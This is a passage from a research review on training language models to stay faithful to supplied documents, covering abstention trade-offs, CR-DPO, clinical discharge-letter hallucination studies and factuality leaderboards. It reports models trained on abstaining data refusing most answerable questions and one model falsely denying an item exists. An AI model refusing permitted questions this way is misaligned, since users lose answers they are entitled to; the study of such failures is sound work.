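| 75% | 37.4 | 5.8 | 48.8 |
| 100% | 99.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Training on more answering data generally leads the model to give more unsupported answers, and training on more abstaining data leads to more needless refusals. At either extreme, the model stops taking the context into account. The balanced mix reduced over-answering by 36 points but increased over-abstention by 6 points. With this mix, the model still failed to answer one in seven answerable questions.

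Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a reward of −1 for both wrong answers and abstentions when the context is sufficient. They found the same general pattern and describe it as robust to the choice of reward. But with a 25% share of answering data, Llama 3.1 8B got both halves right in 67.0% of pairs on the unaltered ConFiQA passages with the original reward and in 1.4% with the new one. Llama 3.2 3B had a similar drop, while Qwen3 4B lost only about 5 points.

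The way GRPO computes advantages may explain the collapse. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the new reward is −1 for all of them, so every advantage is zero and nothing pushes the model back towards answering. The original reward scores a wrong answer higher than an abstention, so a group containing both still pushes the model towards answering.

### Learning to recognise the source

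A balanced mix isn't enough if the two kinds of example come from different datasets. In one experiment, the sufficient contexts all came from the questions that need several passages (multi-hop) and the insufficient ones from SQuAD, where one passage is enough (single-hop). In another, Zhang and colleagues reversed the two. A third version used both contexts for every question. Each cell gives over-answering and then over-abstention for Llama 3.1 8B:

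| Training data | Multi-hop test | Single-hop test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 / 6.5 | 45.4 / 6.0 |
| Sufficient multi-hop, insufficient single-hop | 63.4 / 2.6 | 1.4 / 61.7 |
| Sufficient single-hop, insufficient multi-hop | 3.3 / 95.6 | 83.2 / 1.1 |
| Both contexts for each question | 18.1 / 10.6 | 13.7 / 7.7 |

The model had learned to tell which dataset a question came from and to answer or refuse accordingly. In the reversed version, it refused 96% of the multi-hop questions it could have answered. Qwen3 4B refused only 9.6% under the same conditions.

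Paired training also helped on ConFiQA, which was not in the training data. The share of pairs with both halves right rose from 45.1% to 76.0% with true passages and from 19.1% to 42.4% with altered ones. This is evidence of transfer, especially since the training data had no altered facts. But the same language model rewrote the insufficient passages for both the SQuAD training data and the ConFiQA test, so a trained model might partly be detecting traces of the rewriting. A test with documents that never contained the answer would rule this out.

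Other methods choose which questions the model should refuse based on what it knows. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes R-Tuning as a method in which researchers find the questions a model answers wrongly and make "I don't know" the target answer. Like filtering by what a model can recall, this suits questions without a document but not a model that should follow a text.

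### Refusals outside the training task

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested Trust-Align on material far from its training data, using 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. Of these, 700 can be answered from the game's wiki as it stood in March 2025, and the other 300 concern features that were documented there later. Models may use both retrieved pages and their own knowledge.

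After Trust-Align training, a seven-billion-parameter model correctly abstained on 89.7% of unanswerable questions, up from 57.0%. But it attempted only 42.7% of the answerable questions, and its accuracy on them fell from 57.9% to 24.5%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because this benchmark permits answers from memory, which Trust-Align teaches a model not to give. However, the benchmark's default retriever finds the supporting passage for 91.0% of answerable questions. If Thakur and colleagues used it here, missing evidence can explain only a small part of the refusals.

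Their benchmark also distinguishes refusing to answer from denying that the thing asked about exists. Asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, Gemma 4 31B replied that the context didn't contain the answer. Qwen3 32B, with thinking, claimed that no such item exists and so it would give no protection. The item does exist and was a recent addition. Thakur and colleagues count the denial as an error because nothing in the retrieved pages supports it. A scorer that accepts any response without a direct answer would miss this error.

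### Answers without a passage, and general ability

Training a model to rely on a text could weaken its ability to answer without one. Context-DPO barely changed scores on TruthfulQA, while instruction tuning with passages lowered them on knowledge questions. Zhang and colleagues add scores on several general benchmarks. MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning without a supplied passage, MATH500 tests mathematics, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions. Each cell gives the score before and after paired training:

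| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond | MATH500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.1 / 36.6 | 29.3 / 30.3 | 33.4 / 38.0 | 76.9 / 77.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.7 / 29.1 | 31.8 / 25.3 | 35.0 / 35.0 | 73.0 / 74.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 34.9 / 31.0 | 44.4 / 41.4 | 79.8 / 81.4 | 82.8 / 83.6 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that faithfulness training doesn't affect general ability. That seems right for mathematics and instruction following, whereas Trust-Align badly damaged instruction following in the SSFO comparison. The effect on knowledge is less clear. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so changes in its scores may be noise, but MMLU-Pro has about 12,000, and Qwen3 4B's loss of 3.9 points there is too large to dismiss. In the experiments with different data mixes, all three models scored lowest on MMLU-Pro after training only on abstaining data and highest after training only on answering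 data. Training models to abstain may therefore slightly reduce their accuracy on questions without a passage.

These benchmarks also miss serious damage. After training only on abstaining data, Qwen3 4B refused about 97% of the answerable questions in PFaithBench, yet it scored 80.8 on MATH500 and 84.6 on IFEval, slightly higher than before training. An unchanged general score is therefore no evidence that a model still answers questions about documents. Multiple-choice tests also don't show whether a model has become more reluctant to answer open questions from memory, and none of these experiments measured that reluctance.

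### Whether to trust a wrong passage

In all of these tests, the context is the authority. Zhang and colleagues hold that a model instructed to answer from the context should do so even when it learned something different in training, because that information may be out of date or wrong. On this view, the user or the product's developer chose the text and is responsible for it.

In *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) want a model's trust in a text to depend on how reliable the text is. They call this *situated faithfulness* and define it as the ability to answer correctly whether or not the passage is correct. They score a model by averaging its accuracy with correct passages and its accuracy with wrong ones. This measures factuality, so a model given the altered Apollo passage gains credit for answering "1969".

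When the passage is wrong, a model can only answer correctly from memory. Llama 3 8B answered 47.4% of the questions correctly from memory, so its accuracy with wrong passages can't be much higher than that. Its overall score averages accuracy with correct and wrong passages, so it can't exceed about (100 + 47.4) / 2, or 73.7%.

### Training a model to doubt its text

Their training method, CR-DPO, teaches the model to compare its own answer with the passage. The model first answers from memory. If that answer is wrong, Huang and colleagues give the model a correct passage and use its explanation of why the passage is right as the chosen response. They also falsely tell the model that the passage is wrong and use the resulting explanation as the rejected response. If the remembered answer is right, the chosen explanation supports that answer over the passage, and the rejected one supports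 the passage.

The training set had about 18,000 examples from four sets of questions, with two pairs of explanations for each in the final version. The DPO loss also included an SFT term, a known remedy for likelihood displacement.

One test question was which city Richard Daley ran as mayor for 21 years, and the passage supplied with it wrongly gave Philadelphia. Before training, the model's response listed Daley's years as mayor of Chicago, mentioned how detailed the passage was, and gave Philadelphia as the answer. After training, its response described the passage as deceptive and gave Chicago.

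Each of six datasets pairs its questions with a correct and a wrong passage. GPT-4o wrote many of the wrong ones, but one dataset uses real mistakes from Reddit posts. These are average accuracies over the six:

| Model and method | Correct passages | Wrong passages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary prompt | 91.8 | 10.2 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, reasoning about reliability | 79.5 | 27.5 | 53.5 |
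| Llama 3 8B, CR-DPO | 82.5 | 42.3 | 62.4 |
| GPT-4o mini, ordinary prompt | 93.3 | 10.1 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, warning in the prompt | 91.6 | 46.2 | 68.9 |

Huang and colleagues emphasise a gain of 8.9 points over the untrained model with the same kind of reasoning. With wrong passages, the trained model comes close to its limit of 47.4%. Most of the remaining room for improvement is with correct passages, where it did worse than the ordinary prompt on all six datasets because it had learned to reject some texts it should have accepted.

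The average weights correct and wrong passages equally, but in few real document collections would half the passages be wrong. Compared with the ordinary prompt, CR-DPO loses 9.3 points on correct passages and gains 32.1 on wrong ones, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than about 23% of the passages are wrong. On FreshQA and ClashEval, the two datasets not used in training, the break-even point is about 44%. On FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time, accuracy with correct passages fell from 91.3% to 70.0%. If a model's knowledge is outdated, training it to rely on that knowledge will make it reject the passages that could correct its answers.

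GPT-4o mini did better without training. A prompt that warned of possible errors and placed the question before the passage lowered its score by 1.7 points with correct passages and raised it by 36 points with wrong ones, so the prompt raises the overall score if as few as 5% of passages are wrong. Llama gained much less from the same warning. For a capable model, it may therefore be better to train for strict faithfulness and lift the restriction in the prompt when the texts are doubtful.

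In a version that used only one training dataset, Huang and colleagues also compared explanations written by the model itself with explanations from GPT-4o. The model's own explanations led to scores that were 1.7 points higher on average. Huang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's explanations rely on facts the smaller model doesn't know, which teaches it to make such facts up.

### Where each approach fits

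Strict faithfulness suits tasks that are about the text itself. A lawyer who asks for a contract's notice period needs the one in that contract, even if it is unusual. The same applies to summaries, translations, patient records and company rules that changed last week. The model's memory is little help with these because it has no independent knowledge of a private document. If the texts contained few errors, CR-DPO's losses would exceed its gains.

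Trusting texts according to their reliability suits questions about the world when nobody has checked them. For example, a search product may retrieve forum posts, old pages or text that somebody planted to mislead it. But the model needs correct, current knowledge, so this approach works better for settled facts than for news.

Users would often benefit from seeing both the document's answer and the correct one. For the question about Daley, a model could reply that the document gives Philadelphia but that he was mayor of Chicago. ConFiQA's scoring rule would fail this reply. The rule that Huang and colleagues use for three of their datasets would pass it because it contains the right answer, but would also pass a reply that didn't mention the document. Training a model to give both answers would require a score with separate credit for reporting the text accurately and for pointing out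 the error.

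## Human reading and the record of released models

Most comparisons between training methods have so far relied on automatic scores. A specialist can catch errors that a program may miss, such as a plausible drug dose that isn't in the patient's record, but reading is slow and studies that use it are small. Public leaderboards rank dozens of released models on thousands of texts, but they use other models to score the outputs, so they may miss errors that a specialist could catch.

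### Cleaning a hundred letters by hand

Patients leaving hospital often get a short letter explaining what happened and what to do next. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, trained models to write such letters from the doctors' account of the stay. The accounts and example letters came from deidentified notes from a Boston hospital. The accounts average 552 words and the letters 113.

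Two of the researchers, sixth-year medical students working in a hospital, read 100 doctor-written letters and marked every phrase that the account didn't support. They used eleven labels: nine for kinds of unsupported claim, such as a condition, a medication or a time, one for contradictions, and one for medically wrong claims. General advice like "Please take your medications as prescribed" counted as correct even if the account didn't mention it. The two worked separately, then discussed and settled their differences.

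They found 286 errors, almost three per letter. Most were probably not mistakes by the doctors, who may have relied on other records or on things nobody wrote down. Since a model would still learn to imitate the unsupported claims, Hegselmann and colleagues removed or replaced the marked phrases by hand. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on the 100 original letters and, separately, on the 100 cleaned ones. Both models wrote letters for 20 new patients, and the same two readers marked these letters in shuffled order so that they couldn't tell which model had written each one. GPT-4 also wrote letters for the same patients, both with five example letters in its prompt and with none.

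| Model and examples | Errors per letter | Key facts missing | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, 100 original | 2.60 | 3.77 | 98 |
| Llama 2 70B, 100 cleaned | 1.55 | 3.73 | 96 |
| GPT-4, 5 original | 0.70 | 0.93 | 151 |
| GPT-4, 5 cleaned | 0.40 | 0.97 | 159 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.45 | 0.82 | 165 |

Cleaning reduced Llama's errors by 40%. Length and missing facts hardly changed, so the improvement didn't come from writing less. The comparison is well controlled, because the two training sets differ only in the cleaned phrases. But 20 letters is a small sample, and the number of errors varies a lot from letter to letter. If the two sets of letters are treated as independent, the drop of 1.05 is only about one and a half times its standard error. A patient-by-patient comparison might give a firmer answer.

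One of the printed examples uses a made-up account of a woman with diabetes and pneumonia. The output of the model trained on the original letters called her pneumonia "mild" and told her to raise her dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, to 1,000 mg twice a day, neither of which the account supports. The output of the model trained on the cleaned letters told her to keep taking her medications as before. Both outputs wrongly told her to continue antibiotics at home.

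Across all 20 letters, unsupported conditions fell from 16 to 7 and unsupported medications from 9 to 1, while contradictions went from 3 to 4. The model evidently learned from the cleaned data to add less, but there is no sign that it learned to misread the account less often.

GPT-4 with no examples made far fewer errors than either version of Llama and left out fewer key facts, though its letters were much longer. A hospital choosing a system in 2024 would have gained more from switching models than from cleaning the data.

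### Where readers and programs disagree

The two readers agreed well on how many errors a generated letter contained. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.83. They agreed less on which phrases were wrong. Only 59% of the errors in the final list were ones both readers had found independently. Hegselmann and colleagues also measured the overlap between the phrases the two readers marked, and the F1 score was 44 out of 100.

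Programs did much worse than the readers. GPT-4, prompted with the labelling rules, reached an F1 of 16 against the agreed labels for the generated letters. MedCAT, a program that recognises medical terms, reached 6 when it flagged every term that was in the letter but not in the account. Only about 3% of the terms it flagged matched an error the readers had marked. The matching rules differ slightly, so these figures are only roughly comparable with the readers' 44.

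ROUGE, which measures word overlap, was misleading too. LED, an older summarisation model trained on about 80,000 of the doctors' letters, scored highest (43.8), followed by Llama 2 70B (40.6) and GPT-4 without examples (38.3). The readers ranked the three in the opposite order. LED had learned to imitate the doctors most closely, including their habit of mentioning things missing from the account.

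Ratings of style are unreliable even with trained readers. On a five-point scale, agreement between raters (alpha) was 0.78 for consistency with the account but only 0.22 for coherence, so two people's ratings are weak evidence that training "preserved coherence".

### Preference pairs from a weak detector

Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, used the same hospital's notes with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model writes a letter, a detector marks suspect phrases, and the model revises the letter with the notes as input, several times if necessary. For DPO, the first version is the rejected answer and the revised version is the chosen one. Two clinicians who didn't know which model had written each letter marked its errors independently, and their disagreements were then resolved.

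The table gives total errors for each method. The last two columns are the clinicians' ratings, out of 5, for consistency with the account and for relevance, meaning how well the letter covers the key facts.

| Method | Unsupported claims | Contradictions | Consistency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 21 | 8 | 4.08 | 3.23 |
| SFT on doctors' letters | 50 | 7 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Revision, no detector | 29 | 2 | 3.85 | 4.20 |
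| Revision with MedCAT | 24 | 1 | 4.08 | 4.13 |
| DPO on MedCAT pairs | 7 | 8 | 4.40 | 3.90 |

Seethakantha and colleagues don't state how many letters the clinicians read. The earlier test set covers 20 patients, and each average rating is consistent with 40 scores, which would mean two raters read 20 letters. If they read 20, the model fine-tuned on doctors' letters made 2.85 errors per letter, almost the same as the 2.86 that the first pair of readers found in letters by doctors. The readers were different, so the match may be partly luck, but ordinary SFT seems to have fully passed on the doctors' habit of making these errors.

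DPO cut unsupported claims by two thirds while relevance rose, so the model didn't achieve the reduction by leaving out key facts. Contradictions stayed at 8, more than half of the remaining errors. They had also persisted after Llama 2's training data was cleaned. This is odd because the chosen answers came from the kind of revision done with MedCAT, and letters revised that way contained only one contradiction. One possible explanation is that a model can stop inventing conditions by becoming more cautious in general, but has to read the particular sentence correctly to avoid contradicting it. The counts are small, so the pattern needs a larger test.

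It is also surprising that MedCAT's flags were useful at all, since few had matched real errors in the earlier study. The revision prompt probably explains this. Its instructions were to keep a flagged phrase if the account supports it, so a false alarm did little harm. The model also had to check the letter for missing information. It may therefore have done much of the correcting itself. The study doesn't test training on pairs made by revising without a detector, which would show how much MedCAT contributed.

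The DPO model made 15 errors in total, against 25 for the revision procedure that supplied its chosen answers. This fits the argument for training on SSFO's imperfect "silver" answers. However, the published row is for the best of several versions tried, and picking the best result on a small test tends to overstate a model's accuracy.

For two smaller models, a single clinician counted the errors and language models rated the quality. Llama 3.2 3B's errors fell from 26 to 13, and Gemma 3 4B's only from 15 to 13. The automatic rating of Llama 3.2 3B's consistency rose by just 0.10, whereas the clinicians' rating of the 8B model rose by 0.32 when DPO roughly halved its errors. The models differ, so this is only a hint, but the automatic ratings seem to have barely reflected the improvement.

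The training and test letters were the same kind of document from the same hospital. Seethakantha and colleagues leave open whether the gain would carry over to other medical notes or to text outside medicine.

### Counts depend on the rules and the readers

The labelling rules in *AgenticSum* (2026) would give different counts for the same letters. The method improves clinical summaries while they are being generated and doesn't involve faithfulness training. Its labelling prompt counts every statement without explicit support as an error and forbids any appeal to clinical knowledge, so a reminder to take medications as prescribed would fail unless the note contains it. In the human study, participants saw a clinical note with two summaries, one from a standard model and one from the new method. Side-by-side reading suits a choice between two products, but it is less useful for finding out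 which kinds of error a training method removed.

Readers applying similar rules can differ as well. Seethakantha and colleagues' clinicians found 36 errors in GPT-5's letters and 29 in those of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, although they rated GPT-5 higher for relevance (4.08 against 3.23). Hegselmann and colleagues' readers had found only 9 errors in GPT-4's 20 letters. Either GPT-5 adds more unsupported detail than GPT-4 did, or Seethakantha and colleagues' clinicians were stricter. We can't tell which from these figures, because the two groups didn't read the same letters.

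### Two leaderboards

Google DeepMind (2024) launched the FACTS Grounding benchmark with a public leaderboard of released models. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average across four kinds of factuality test and scored 69.0% (±2.1 points) on the grounding part. The judges therefore failed nearly a third of its responses, though a single unsupported claim is enough to fail a whole response.

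The published margin of error is about what chance variation among 1,719 requests would produce, so it doesn't cover the judges' mistakes. Google built the benchmark, the top model and one of the two current judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges in the first version favoured their own models by about 3%. If the new judges do the same, averaging their scores would leave a bias of about 1.6 points, nearly as large as the margin of error.

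Vectara, which sells retrieval software and the commercial version of the HHEM verifier, runs a leaderboard of how often models hallucinate in summaries. It gives each model an article and tells it to write a summary using only that article, in less than 20% of the article's length. HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the published hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. Shortly after Gemini 3 Pro was released, Vectara replaced the original 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens, from fields such as law, medicine and finance. About half are complex texts, such as a technical manual for an electronic device.

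Rates rose sharply on the new articles. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. The models had more flagged summaries on complex articles than on simple ones, and generally more on long articles than on short ones.

When a model declines to summarise an article, Vectara leaves that article out of the rate. The published list of the best 25 models therefore includes only those that answered at least 95% of the time. Even so, in the worst case, a model that refused 5% of the articles and would have failed on all of them could have a rate of 3.3% instead of about 8%.

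Other rankings differ. The University of Hong Kong's *Beware AI's Tall Tales* tested 37 Chinese and American models in a Chinese-language context and placed two versions of GPT-5 first and second. Its tests covered false statements about the world as well as departures from a given context, so a model with wide knowledge could rank high even if its summaries were less faithful. A separate score for summaries would be more useful to a buyer who needs them to be faithful.

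### The same rate with different causes

Vectara's sample is large enough that chance has little effect on the results, but its verifier may judge some models' summaries more strictly than others'. Suppose the verifier catches half of the summaries with unsupported claims. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the good ones, a published rate of 13.6% means about 24% of the summaries contain an unsupported claim. If it wrongly flags 10% of the good ones, the same published rate means about 9% do.

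The second case could arise for a model that paraphrases a lot, because the verifiers that Godbole and Jia tested tended to reject supported claims in unfamiliar wording. We don't know whether HHEM has this weakness to the same degree, but the weakness would favour models that copy. Vectara publishes the average length of each model's summaries, and a figure for how much the summaries copy would also help readers judge the ranking.

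Progress over time is just as hard to judge, because a model's score before a benchmark changes can't be compared with a newer model's score afterward. Vectara's earlier announcement, *HHEM 2.1*, introduced a new leaderboard with a new verifier, and the later change replaced the articles and altered the prompt. FACTS Grounding kept its requests but changed its judges. Vectara keeps its articles private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but prevents outsiders from checking the verdicts.

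Developers can also train with the open version of HHEM, as REFO did. If the commercial version makes the same mistakes as the open one, a higher leaderboard rank would be due partly to errors that HHEM misses.

### Tracing a score back to training

Even a perfectly measured difference between two released models wouldn't show that faithfulness training caused it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Pro come from the same company, but a new model usually differs from an older one in size, data and several stages of training. Developers seldom publish versions of a commercial model that differ in only one of these. A company may well have trained its model to avoid unsupported claims, but the model may rank well for another reason, such as a plainer style.

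Vectara notes that many of the models with high rates are "thinking" models. In Zhang and colleagues' paired test, thinking usually increased over-answering, which supports a connection. The leaderboard alone can't separate the effect of thinking from other differences between these models and the rest. Their summaries may also be more detailed, as GPT-5's letters were, which makes it harder to pass a test that scores the whole summary.

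Open releases such as Tulu-3 allow a better comparison because researchers can test a checkpoint from each stage of training. A commercial developer could publish similar results without releasing its checkpoints by testing the model before and after each stage with the same documents and verifier.

People would still have to read some of the outputs. Readers in Hegselmann and colleagues' study needed 12 to 18 minutes per letter. At that pace, one person would need about 1,900 hours to check a single model's summaries of all 7,700 articles on Vectara's leaderboard. A random sample of 200 would take about 50 hours, or somewhat more for the longest articles, and would be enough to tell a true rate of 9% from one of 24%.
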